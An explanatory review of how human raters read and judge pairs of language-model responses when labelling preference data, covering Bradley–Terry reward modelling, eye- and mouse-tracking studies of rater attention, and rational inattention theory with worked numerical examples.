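# How human raters spend attention and effort when labelling preference data

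## What does a rater do, and what is the label taken to mean?

Developers of large language models ask people to compare the models' outputs, then train the models on the answers. Usually, a person sees a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. That person is a rater, though papers also say annotator, labeller or crowdworker. The recorded answer is a preference label. Most methods that use these labels to change a model's behaviour are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

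To compare two responses, a rater has to read both, work out what the prompt asked for and, if the responses make factual claims, decide whether to check them. Raters differ in how much of this work they do, and the label doesn't show how much a given rater did. Anyone who trains a model on preference labels therefore has to assume something about how a rater's choice relates to the quality of the two responses.

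### One comparison, from prompt to label

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic released a large set of comparisons between model responses, which researchers still use. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected them. A crowdworker asked a model for help with some task, saw two possible responses, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued from there. Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but it did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

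In one item from this set, a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other brings up mayonnaise and mustard, claims that people use mayonnaise as a weapon, and offers more recipes. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) gave this item to new raters in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, a study of which words raters read, using instructions adapted from Anthropic's. One rater chose the mayonnaise response. The mouse-tracking record shows that this rater dwelt on the sentence about weapons, but the label doesn't record whether the rater read it.

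The training set keeps the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Anthropic's interface also let crowdworkers say how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone who trains on comparisons reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected" in this way.

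Developers don't need preference labels for some tasks, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run the tests on a piece of code, and they can train on those results directly. According to Lambert, developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when they want to know which explanation is clearer. Companies also buy human comparisons to evaluate finished models. Arena, which runs a public site where people compare chatbots, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of offering comparison tests to businesses.

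The outputs that raters compare can now be much longer. In the 2022 comparisons that de Langis and colleagues sampled, excluding the longest tenth, the chosen responses averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare research reports with citations, on subjects such as law, science and health. Under their guidelines, raters write down the query's requirements, read each report in full, and go through the two side by side before choosing. The suggested time is 10 to 15 minutes a pair. Lv, Zhou and colleagues set this order because raters commonly settle on a preference after skimming the first few paragraphs.

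The form allows no ties. Under the guidelines, raters should prefer a report that answers the question better over one that is more complete. They also write a short reason for each choice, which Lv and colleagues use for audits and not for training. At least three raters judge each pair, and the majority decides the label. Lv and colleagues used 5,651 of these comparisons to train and test a model that writes marking schemes for reports. Those schemes supplied the reward for training a report-writing system.

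### From labels to rewards

The more common use of a label is to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant. The developers first fine-tuned a language model on example answers that people had written. Raters then ranked outputs from the model, and the developers trained a reward model to predict which outputs the raters would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely. Raters don't label the responses in this last step, so whatever the reward model learned from the earlier labels, including their mistakes, shapes the language model.

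To fit a reward model, developers need a formula that connects its scores to raters' choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B), the chance that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The log odds of choosing A equal the difference in reward. Suppose the teriyaki response has a reward of 2 and the mayonnaise response a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the chance of choosing the teriyaki response is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Under the model, then, roughly one rater in four would choose the worse response. The chance of choosing the better response is 50% for a difference of 0, 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the differences.

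Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Each label adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring the teriyaki response and 1.31 for one favouring the mayonnaise response. The unexpected label also moves the scores about 2.7 times as much (0.73 against 0.27). This larger change is desirable if the reward model was wrong about the pair but not if the rater slipped, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

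Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. In the reinforcement learning step, developers penalise the language model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under such a penalty, the best language model for a given reward also reveals that reward. Apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is

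λ × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. (They write it as β, which is also the usual letter for the rationality parameter, a different quantity.) The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model on the labels directly. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It removes a stage of training but keeps the same reading of the label.

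There is some evidence that the formula describes raters' choices well. Bai and colleagues took reward models trained on the helpfulness comparisons and checked how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scored response. The rate closely followed the Bradley–Terry curve. The scores therefore predict what crowdworkers pick, but not necessarily what they would have picked after a more careful reading.

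### The rationality parameter

A slightly more general formula multiplies the reward difference by a rationality parameter, β:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows the rater comes closer to always choosing the response with the higher reward. With a reward difference of 1, a β of 0.25 gives a 56% chance of choosing the better response and a β of 3 gives 95%. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives this behaviour from the assumption that a person settles for a good-enough option. The larger the shortfall the person will accept, the lower β is. Plain Bradley–Terry sets β to 1 (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

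The exact value of β hardly matters if it is the same for every label. If it were always 0.5, a plain Bradley–Terry fit would find reward differences half their proper size but rank the responses in the same order. Assuming that β is constant is a stronger assumption, because it means a label that a rater reached after 15 minutes of reading counts as much as one that took 15 seconds. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add that a fixed β treats every departure from the rater's real preference as random noise, when some departures are systematic.

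*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler model of carelessness, in which a rater either treats a comparison carefully or answers at random. In the earlier pair, a careful rater chooses the better response 73% of the time. If raters are careful on 70% of comparisons, they choose it about 66% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives a reward difference of 0.67 instead of 1.

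Estimating β is an obvious remedy, but labels alone aren't enough to do it. β and the reward difference enter the formula only as a product, so an inattentive rater and a pair of similar responses can produce the same labels. According to the survey, estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning comparisons whose rewards are already known. Horter and colleagues instead had a language model guess which labels reflected a cognitive bias, and lowered β for those. The models they trained this way chose biased answers less often. However, they built their labels from test questions and made the biased answer win three times out of four by default, so it is still unclear how well the method works on labels from ordinary raters.

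### Three causes of an even split

If 55 of 100 raters choose response A, a Bradley–Terry fit gives A a reward advantage of 0.2, which implies that the two responses are about equally good. That may be correct, since some data collectors seek out close pairs. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each query, reasoning that easy comparisons provide little information. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of experts judging answers from research systems, found that the experts agreed less when the systems were close in quality, and substantially more when the comparison covered only a strong, a middling and a weak system.

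The same split can come from raters who want different things. If 56 of 100 raters value A above B by 3 and the other 44 value B above A by 3, about 55 will choose A, though hardly anyone is indifferent. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of responses to open-ended prompts, where several answers may be equally valid, and found that the spread of labels varied widely between examples. Agreement also varied by subject among raters of the reports that Lv and colleagues studied. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.50 for law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts. A single reward cannot represent both groups when raters want different things, but *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes models that give each rater a separate reward function, built from shared components.

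Or one response may be much better in a way that few raters notice. For example, one of two fluent reports might misstate a regulation deep in its ninth section. A rater who knew this would value the other report higher by 4. If finding the error takes an hour, most raters won't find it, and β for this pair might be 0.05. The product is again 0.2, so the split is again 55 to 45. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls such comparisons "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close", and treats β as a measure of attention that varies from pair to pair. Xing regards the hidden case as the dangerous one for AI safety, because if the split is taken to mean that the reports are nearly equal, the reward model gives the language model almost no extra reward for avoiding the error.

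Asking the same rater twice can help show whether raters disagree because their preferences differ. Raters with firm but opposed preferences should each repeat their own answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small sample, but firm differences in values cannot explain why a rater's own answers change. Repeating the comparison also cannot show whether the responses were close in quality or differed in a way that was hard to notice. Testing that would require giving the raters more time or pointing out the error, then checking whether the split in their preferences changes.

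### Agreement and accuracy

Papers on preference data usually report agreement, meaning how often raters give the same label. Most preference tasks have no independently established correct answer, so there is no way to measure accuracy, meaning how often labels match such an answer.

The 63% agreement rate from Anthropic's 2022 data is now mainly of historical interest. It measures how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 320 examples, not how often the crowdworkers agreed with one another. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor but suspected that the examples were unrepresentative. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a 2026 study by Lv and colleagues, any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Random guessing would give 50% and 25%. In *SocialArena* (2026), all three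 raters agreed on only 39.2% of items, but they chose from four options, and random guessing would give 6.25%. These rates are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the number of options and on how close the outputs are.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on their labels, and say most of their own model's remaining errors come from truly ambiguous pairs. Both claims seem too strong. Their test labels are majority votes, and a model can match the majority more often than two individual raters match each other. Raters could also have disagreed because some of them missed differences between the reports, which are long.

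Even where a correct answer exists, agreement between raters is a poor measure of their accuracy. If two equally accurate raters make errors independently, they will agree 71.4% of the time whether each is right 83% of the time or 17% of the time. Raters' errors are often not independent, because a check that is tedious for one rater is tedious for all of them. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing broken web links, which a single click would have revealed. If every rater skips that check, they can all choose the same wrong response.

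## Which parts of the responses do raters read?

A label can reflect only what the rater took in. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups recorded what raters looked at while comparing model responses. The recordings indicate that raters skip part of the text, more often near the end of a response than near the beginning. The groups seem to disagree about whether raters give more attention to the response they choose or the one they reject, and part of the disagreement comes from differences in how the groups recorded reading.

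### Eye trackers, webcams and blurred text

An eye tracker in a laboratory estimates where on the screen a person is looking, typically 60 times a second in these studies. A reader's eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second (a fixation), then jump to another, usually forwards but sometimes back. Software assigns each fixation to the nearest word, so researchers can add up the time spent on each word and count the skipped words (those with no fixations) and backward jumps. According to *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025), readers spend longer on text that is harder to process and skip fewer of its words. A long reading time can therefore mean that the reader is interested or that the sentence is badly written.

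Eye trackers are the most precise of the three methods, but their recordings still need correcting. The recorded position tends to drift up or down, and a small drift puts the reader on the wrong line. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by checking each fixation that landed on a new line. If it was further to the right than the previous one, they moved it back to the line the person had been reading. Participants also have to come to the laboratory and calibrate the tracker, and researchers choose texts that fit on one screen, so these studies have few participants and short responses. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues analysed data from 24 people, who read responses of about 58 words. In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 38 students, who read texts of about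 65 words.

Even a perfect recording of eye movements would not show which words a reader neglected, because people skip many words when reading normally. *Lexical processing strongly affects reading times but not skipping during natural reading* (2023) reports that word length and the position of the eyes accounted for nearly all of the skipping that the researchers could explain.

Webcams let researchers reach people at home, but they are much less precise than laboratory eye trackers. Most of these studies use WebGazer, a free program that runs in the browser. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) reports a median error of 3.72 degrees of visual angle for webcams, against 0.76 in the laboratory. The images in that study were 30 degrees wide, so the webcam was typically off by about an eighth of the image's width. *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction*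 (2023) gives WebGazer's error as 175 to 210 pixels, which covers several lines of ordinary text. Webcams also separate left from right better than up from down, according to a comparison described in *WebQAmGaze* (2023). They can therefore show which of two side-by-side responses a rater is looking at, but not reliably which line. Among ten people in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (2024), WebGazer's accuracy averaged 20% for the four who wore glasses and 54% for the rest.

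The third method doesn't use a camera. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (Wilcox, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced a display that blurs all the text except a small area around the mouse pointer. People move the mouse to read, and researchers use the pointer's position as a proxy for gaze. Readers can still skip words and go back. Their reading times correlate strongly with those from eye trackers, according to *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025). Researchers can recruit hundreds of people online.

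However, blurring changes the task. Raters can't glance ahead to see whether the next paragraph adds anything, and they have to move the mouse to read each line. This might make them skip more than they would on an ordinary page, but it might also make them concentrate. When de Langis and colleagues piloted the method on longer texts, 20 of 68 participants commented on the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, some because the small window helped them focus, and seven disliked it because it slowed them down.

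### What raters did with blurred text

De Langis and colleagues then used blurred text to build PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They recruited 300 native English speakers with approval ratings of at least 95% on Prolific, a crowdwork site. Each person judged 10 pairs of responses, and three people judged each pair. The instructions asked them to read the dialogue and both responses carefully.

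The main measure is word coverage, the share of words on which the pointer rested for at least 160 milliseconds. It averaged 55% for the responses and 59% for the prompt. Coverage of 55% doesn't mean that raters ignored 45% of the content. De Langis and colleagues expected coverage well below 100% because readers don't dwell on words like "a" or "the", and the participants whom Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tracked in the laboratory also fixated on only about half of the words.

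The position of the skipped words is better evidence that raters stopped early. Raters rarely skipped words at the start of a response, apart from the speaker label, and skipped more as the response went on. The increase was steepest in rejected responses. Ordinary skipping of short words is unlikely to explain this, because short words are not concentrated at the ends of responses.

Raters also skipped more words in rejected responses than in chosen ones, 21.7 against 15.6 on average. The size of this difference is unclear because de Langis and colleagues don't define a skipped word. The figures can't be counts of all the words outside coverage, because coverage of 55% would leave around 60 words uncovered in a response of average length. They may be percentages, or they may use a looser standard of what counts as read.

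De Langis and colleagues found that in 54% of trials, raters left the prompt or a response and later came back to it, not counting visits of under a second. Raters returned to the response they chose in 38.4% of trials, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected response in 25.4%. The paper's abstract describes returns to the prompt as rare, although they were slightly more frequent than returns to the rejected response. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74.0% went back to their chosen response last, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check before submitting.

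Raters moved between sections an average of 2.47 times per trial. Reading the prompt and both responses once takes two moves. Given how often raters re-read each section, they would have averaged at least 2.9 moves if everyone had visited all three sections. Either some raters skipped a section or the two measures count visits differently.

De Langis and colleagues found no relation between re-reading and how similar the two responses were in meaning. This is a weak test of whether raters re-read most when the responses are hard to tell apart, since two responses can cover the same points and still differ in quality. Re-reading differed more clearly between individual raters. Few of them re-read in all ten trials or in none.

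### Reading and agreement

Raters in PreferRead didn't agree much. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.25, which for a choice between two options means two raters gave the same label roughly 62% of the time. De Langis and colleagues compared the reading of raters who agreed and raters who disagreed.

Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed, while going back and forth between the two responses, which de Langis and colleagues call a loop, was more common among those who disagreed. About 18% of trials contained a loop, although the paper defines a loop as at least one round trip in one place and at least two in another. The findings are compatible if a single return to a response is usually a check, while repeated trips mean that the rater can't decide. Both relationships are weak. The reported test results, based on about 3,000 judgements, correspond to correlations of about 0.06.

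Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word against 315. Over two responses of average length the difference comes to about six seconds. It may reflect hard pairs more than raters' habits, since a close call makes people both slow down and disagree. (Time as a measure of how strongly a rater prefers one response is a large subject of its own.)

Coverage was almost the same among raters who agreed (58%) and those who disagreed (57%). Even raters who agreed mostly dwelt on different words. Their overlap was 0.16 on a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical sets), compared with 0.13 for raters who disagreed. After correcting for the number of tests, De Langis and colleagues found that this difference only approached significance.

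### Rejected responses in the laboratory

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They took 360 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and picked two responses to each prompt that were ranked far apart. Participants, all with at least a master's degree, saw the prompt, rated each response in turn and then chose between them. They could skip up to 15 of their 45 prompts if they felt unqualified to judge.

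Participants read rejected responses more slowly than chosen ones and made more fixations per word on them. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the rejected response took longer per word in fewer than six pairs out of ten. The difference was slightly larger, about a quarter of a standard deviation, for responses that all three participants in a group had judged the same way.

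"Rejected" here refers to the ranking by OpenAssistant's volunteers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept those labels so that their results would apply to the dataset as developers use it. But their participants often preferred the "rejected" response: they made the same choice as the volunteers in only 58% of trials, and in 42% in one of the eight groups.

This makes it unlikely that the participants' own preferences produced the difference. If people read more slowly when they dislike a response, the effect would count towards the "rejected" response in 58% of trials and the "chosen" one in the other 42%, so only 16% of it would remain in the average. To produce the observed difference, the original effect would have to be about six times as large, well over one standard deviation.

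The wording of the responses is a more plausible cause. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues repeated the comparison using reading times predicted from the text alone by a model trained on records of ordinary reading. The predicted times were also longer for rejected responses, though the gap was smaller and was not significant for the unanimous responses. Some of the rejected responses were probably harder to read. The chosen responses were also longer, which may have lowered their average reading time per word if people skimmed them.

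A study by He and colleagues gives another reason to be cautious about eye-movement measures. Students read two texts in turn and then saw both together to rate them. They tended to read the better text more slowly for the area it covered, contrary to what He and colleagues had predicted, and to make more backward eye movements in it. But their total fixation time tended to be longer on the worse text. These opposite results are hard to interpret, because anyone who reads slowly or goes back also spends more time fixating. This study also used existing labels from a public benchmark to determine which text was better, although the students' ratings matched those labels 80% of the time.

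### Side-by-side responses on a webcam

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to ordinary chatbot use. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 questions from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site. Workers picked topics they were likely to have heard of but not to know well, and asked at least three questions of their own about each. For 695 questions, they saw answers from two models side by side and said which they preferred. Chang and colleagues recorded gaze by webcam and the position of the mouse about ten times a second. The text was not blurred, so workers could read without moving the mouse.

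On average, workers looked more at the early part of a response than at the rest. They read short responses quickly and went back over them. With longer ones, they spent more of their time near the beginning and advanced more slowly. They also read the left response faster than the right. They looked most at the opening words of the right response, and at the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines of the left one. Webcam tracking is poor at telling lines apart, so this last detail is less certain than the general tendency to look near the top, which also appeared in the mouse movements for longer responses.

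Reading varied a lot around these averages. Chang and colleagues sorted the gaze records into clusters with similar paths through the text. In some clusters, the worker read steadily to the end. In others, the worker read up to a certain point and then went back, and in one, the worker barely read the response. The clusters group readings rather than workers, so the same worker could read one response closely and ignore the next. Chang and colleagues had already removed 24 of their original 83 workers, after flagging people whose gaze covered too little of the text and checking their written summaries, so unfiltered crowdworkers may well read less.

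Mouse and gaze records give some indication of which response a worker preferred. Reward models that saw only the question and the two answers predicted the preference about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 64% using measures of reading. Workers were more likely to prefer a response the further they read into it and the more time they spent on it.

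The improvement is probably smaller than the difference between those two numbers. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measures using all of the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on, which tends to inflate accuracy. With every measure included, accuracy was 61%. The text-only figure is also uncertain by up to 3.5 points. Most of the gain came from the mouse measures, as adding gaze to them raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. The mouse is informative mainly for long responses, where workers have to put the pointer in the text box to scroll. For short responses, the pointer's position was only weakly related to where workers were looking.

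### Which response gets more attention?

The four studies differ in layout, labels and measures all at once.

| Study | How raters saw the responses | Whose labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Together, blurred | The raters' own | Fewer skipped words and more re-reading in the chosen response |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | One at a time | Earlier volunteers' | More time and more fixations per word in the rejected response |
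| Chang and colleagues | Side by side | The raters' own | More time on the preferred response, and further reading into it |
| He and colleagues | One at a time, then together to rate | A public benchmark's | Direction depends on the measure |

A rater can read more of one response but spend more time per word on the other. Suppose she compares two 100-word responses. She reads 70 words of the one she chooses, at 0.30 seconds each, and 50 words of the one she rejects, at 0.36 seconds each. The chosen response gets more coverage and more total time (21 seconds against 18), but the rejected one gets more time per word read. If both responses stay on the screen and she goes back over the words she read in the chosen one for another 6 seconds, its time per word read rises to 0.39 seconds, and it is then higher on all three measures. A rater who sees the responses one at a time can't go back in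 this way while reading.

This explains only part of the conflict. The rejected responses in OASST-ETC also had more fixations per word, and that average includes words with no fixations, so slower reading of fewer words can't account for it. How each study labelled responses as chosen or rejected seems to matter more. Both studies that used the raters' own choices and kept the two responses on the page found that raters gave more attention to the response they chose. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues in effect tested whether people read more slowly when reading text that others ranked lower. Rerunning their analysis with the participants' own choices would be a useful test.

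The recordings don't establish that attention causes the choice, because nobody in these studies controlled how much of each response a rater read. Raters may read on because they like a response, or come to like it because they read more of its good points. They may also have already decided and be checking their choice.

### Is it careless to stop early?

De Langis and colleagues call the habit of deciding before reading to the end "cognitive economy", and there is a reasonable case for it. If the first lines of a response misunderstand the question, the rest is unlikely to make up for that. Raters skipped most in the responses they rejected, which fits this account and is also what one would expect if attention takes effort. If early stopping were mainly carelessness, one might expect lower coverage among raters who disagreed, but they found practically no difference.

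De Langis and colleagues take the coverage result to mean that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of labels. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because two raters who both stop halfway have judged the same openings and will often agree. If one response goes wrong in its last paragraph, they will both miss it. Such errors could be detected only in comparisons with a known correct answer, which PreferRead doesn't have. Coverage is also an average over the whole text, so it doesn't distinguish a rater who skipped filler throughout from one who never saw the ending. De Langis and colleagues also left out the 1.9% of trials in which raters covered less than a tenth of the words. They suspected accidental clicks, but this would also have excluded any rater who had hardly read anything.

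Whether it makes sense to stop reading early depends on how often the unread part would have changed the rater's choice. If this happens in 3 pairs out of 100, a rater who stops halfway saves half the reading and still gives 97 of the labels they would have given after a full reading. That is worthwhile for the rater, but it may not be for the developer, because the other three labels all concern responses whose important strengths or faults come late, so the errors don't cancel out.

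The figure is probably higher than 3 for some kinds of text and lower for others, but no one has measured it. The responses in PreferRead were short. In a research report of several thousand words, a decisive error can appear many pages after the rater has formed an opinion.

De Langis and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, adding comprehension questions about the later text to make raters finish both responses. A question about the final paragraph would give raters a reason to open it, but they could look for the one fact they need without weighing the paragraph in their judgement. If the questions always concern the ending, raters may learn to read the ending and skim the middle. Researchers could test the idea by placing a serious error in the second half of one response in each pair and giving only some raters the questions. If raters with the questions read more of the text but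 choose the response with the error just as often as the other raters, the extra reading has not improved the labels.

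## How does the cost of attention shape a choice?

A rater who stops reading halfway saves effort but may miss something that would have changed the label. Economists call the study of this trade-off rational inattention. In this theory, people can't take in everything in front of them, but they can choose what to take in, and they continue only while a better decision is worth the extra effort.

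Rational inattention began in macroeconomics, as an explanation of why prices and spending respond slowly to news. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line. Sims (2010), in *Rational Inattention and Monetary Economics*, still described the approach as in its early stages. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out what it implies for a choice between a few options, the case that matters for raters. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review this result and related research.

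### Putting a price on information

The theory uses mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's work on communication, to measure how much a rater has taken in. It is the average amount by which knowing the rater's choice would reduce your uncertainty about the facts. If the rater chooses without reading, you learn nothing from the choice about which response is better, and the mutual information is zero. If both responses were equally likely to be better and the rater always picks the better one, knowing the choice removes all your uncertainty. The mutual information is then one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

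To write this as a formula, let x stand for the facts about a pair, such as which response is better and by how much. Let g(x) be the probability the rater gives those facts before reading, P(a|x) the chance that the rater chooses response a when the facts are x, and P(a) the chance of choosing a averaged over all the possible facts. The mutual information is

I = Σₓ g(x) Σₐ P(a|x) log( P(a|x) / P(a) )

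Each logarithm compares how often the rater chooses a response given these facts with how often the rater chooses it in general. With natural logarithms, one bit is 0.69 units.

The rater then picks the chances P(a|x) that maximise

Σₓ g(x) Σₐ P(a|x) U(a, x) − κ I

where U(a, x) is the rater's payoff from choosing a, and κ is the information cost, meaning what one unit of information costs the rater. In this model the rater doesn't decide which words to read. The rater decides how closely the choice should follow the facts, and pays more for following them more closely.

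The main argument for using mutual information to measure effort comes from coding theory. With the most efficient code, mutual information is proportional to the average number of symbols a person has to receive to learn what they want to know. If each symbol takes the same effort, then effort is also proportional to mutual information. Maćkowiak and colleagues regard this measure as a good benchmark but not as universally valid.

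### Deriving the choice rule

Suppose that, for some facts x, the rater sometimes chooses A and sometimes B. If the rater's plan is the best available, choosing A slightly more often and B slightly less often can't improve it. Each unit of probability that the rater moves to A adds U(A, x) to the payoff and κ log(P(A|x)/P(A)) to the cost. (The change in P(A) itself has no further effect, because its contributions cancel.) The same reasoning applies to B, so the net gains must be equal:

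U(A, x) − κ log( P(A|x) / P(A) ) = U(B, x) − κ log( P(B|x) / P(B) )

Moving the terms around gives

log( P(A|x) / P(B|x) ) = log( P(A) / P(B) ) + ( U(A, x) − U(B, x) ) / κ

If the rater's payoff from choosing a response is the value of that response, the last bracket is the value difference, Δ, and the log odds of choosing A are η + βΔ. The attention multiplier, β, equals 1/κ and takes the place of the rationality parameter in the more general Bradley–Terry formula. The default, η, depends only on what the rater expected before reading and on how much effort reading takes.

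When the rater expects neither response to be better, η is zero and the rule has the Bradley–Terry form. A rater who sensibly limits their reading then produces labels that fit the model developers already assume. But in this theory, wrong labels occur because the rater chose not to gather more information, so their rate should change when the payoff or the cost of attention changes.

Xing derives the same rule for a rater comparing two model responses, with a κ that can differ from pair to pair. The rule gives the probability of each label for a fixed set of facts, not the average over everything the rater might have found. The derivation fails if the rater already knows the payoff difference, because there is then nothing to learn. Xing therefore treats the formula as an assumption motivated by the theory, and lets η also cover influences outside the theory, such as the order and format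 of the responses.

### A worked example

Suppose a correct label is worth 1 to the rater, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the two responses are equally likely to be better. Choosing the better response is then always worth 1 more than choosing the other, so the log odds of a correct label are 1/κ. Accuracy is 88% if κ is 0.5, 73% if κ is 1 and 62% if κ is 2.

A rater might settle for 73% accuracy because each improvement takes more effort than the one before. At accuracy p, a small improvement takes effort equal to κ log(p/(1 − p)) times its size. This multiplier is zero at 50%, so the first glance takes almost no effort. When κ is 1, the multiplier reaches 1 at 73%, and beyond that point further reading takes more effort than it is worth. Getting to 88% would take about three times as much information as getting to 73%.

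Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of pairs and the rater knows this. The rater could then reach 70% accuracy by always choosing the longer one, without reading either.

| κ | Accuracy with even odds | Accuracy when the longer response is better in 70% of pairs | How often the rater picks the longer one | How often the rater finds a better shorter one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 88% | 76% | 70% |
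| 1 | 73% | 73% | 93% | 16% |
| 2 | 62% | 70% | 100% | 0% |

The row for κ = 1 follows from a property of the Shannon cost. A rater who reads anything ends up 73% sure that the chosen response is better, whichever response it is and whatever the starting odds. The longer response is therefore better in 73.1% of the pairs where the rater picks it and in 26.9% of the pairs where the rater picks the shorter one. Since the longer response is better in 70% of all pairs, the rater must pick it 93% of the time. The shorter response is better in 30 out of 100 pairs, and the rater picks it in about 5 of those.

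The rater's default is now log(0.93/0.07), or about 2.6, while being the better response adds only 1. The rater follows a pattern 93% of the time even though it holds only 70% of the time, because a rater who trusts the pattern also reads less. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe the same effect in hiring, where an employer who expects applicants from one group to be somewhat better hires from that group more often than the difference in quality would justify.

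At κ = 2 the rater stops reading. Information is useful only if it might change the choice, and a quick look that lowers the rater's confidence in the longer response from 70% to 60% does not change it. Finding evidence strong enough to reverse the choice would take more attention than it is worth at this κ. The cut-off is κ = 1/log(70/30), or about 1.18, and above it the rater picks the longer response every time.

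Accuracy is a poor guide to how much this rater reads. At κ = 2, the rater is 70% accurate when reading nothing, but only 62% accurate when the odds are even and the rater reads a little. In the 70% case, accuracy differs by only 3 points between κ = 1 and κ = 2, but the labels at κ = 2 contain no information except which response was longer.

All this assumes the rater is right that longer responses are better 70% of the time. Suppose they are better only half of the time, but the rater still believes 70% and κ is 1. The rater still picks the longer response about nine times in ten, and accuracy falls from 73% to 57%. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that the theory works equally well with mistaken beliefs, but that mistakes do more damage in this theory because they also affect what people choose to look at.

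### What the theory predicts

Several predictions follow that researchers can test:

- Attention rises with the stakes. Doubling the value of a correct label has the same effect as halving κ, so in the even-odds example with κ = 1 accuracy would rise from 73% to 88%.
- Raters find large differences more often than small ones, as long as more is at stake when the difference is large. The employer rarely turns away an outstanding applicant but often gets borderline cases wrong.
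- Reading stops when more of it would not pay. A rater who only has to pick one response has no use for knowing how much better it is, which is a reason to be careful with ratings of preference strength.
- Cheap cues decide where checking is expensive. Length is visible at a glance, so it can settle a comparison that would otherwise take an hour of fact-checking.
- Some comparisons get no attention. With a strong enough expectation or a high enough cost, the rater considers only one option.

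Attention should also go to things that vary. If links have worked in nearly every response a rater has seen, the rater has little reason to click on the next one.

Other models make some of the same predictions. Any model in which people see the facts imperfectly produces random mistakes, and Maćkowiak and colleagues say that people respond to stakes in most models of costly information. So if people answer more accurately at higher pay in an experiment, that supports the idea that attention is costly, but it doesn't show that mutual information is the right measure of the cost.

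### Counting coloured balls

The most direct tests use tasks that anyone could get right with enough patience. Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed students from Columbia and New York University a screen of 100 red and blue balls. There was no time limit, and participants had to stay until everyone in the session had finished, so rushing didn't get them out sooner. A few counted every ball, but most didn't.

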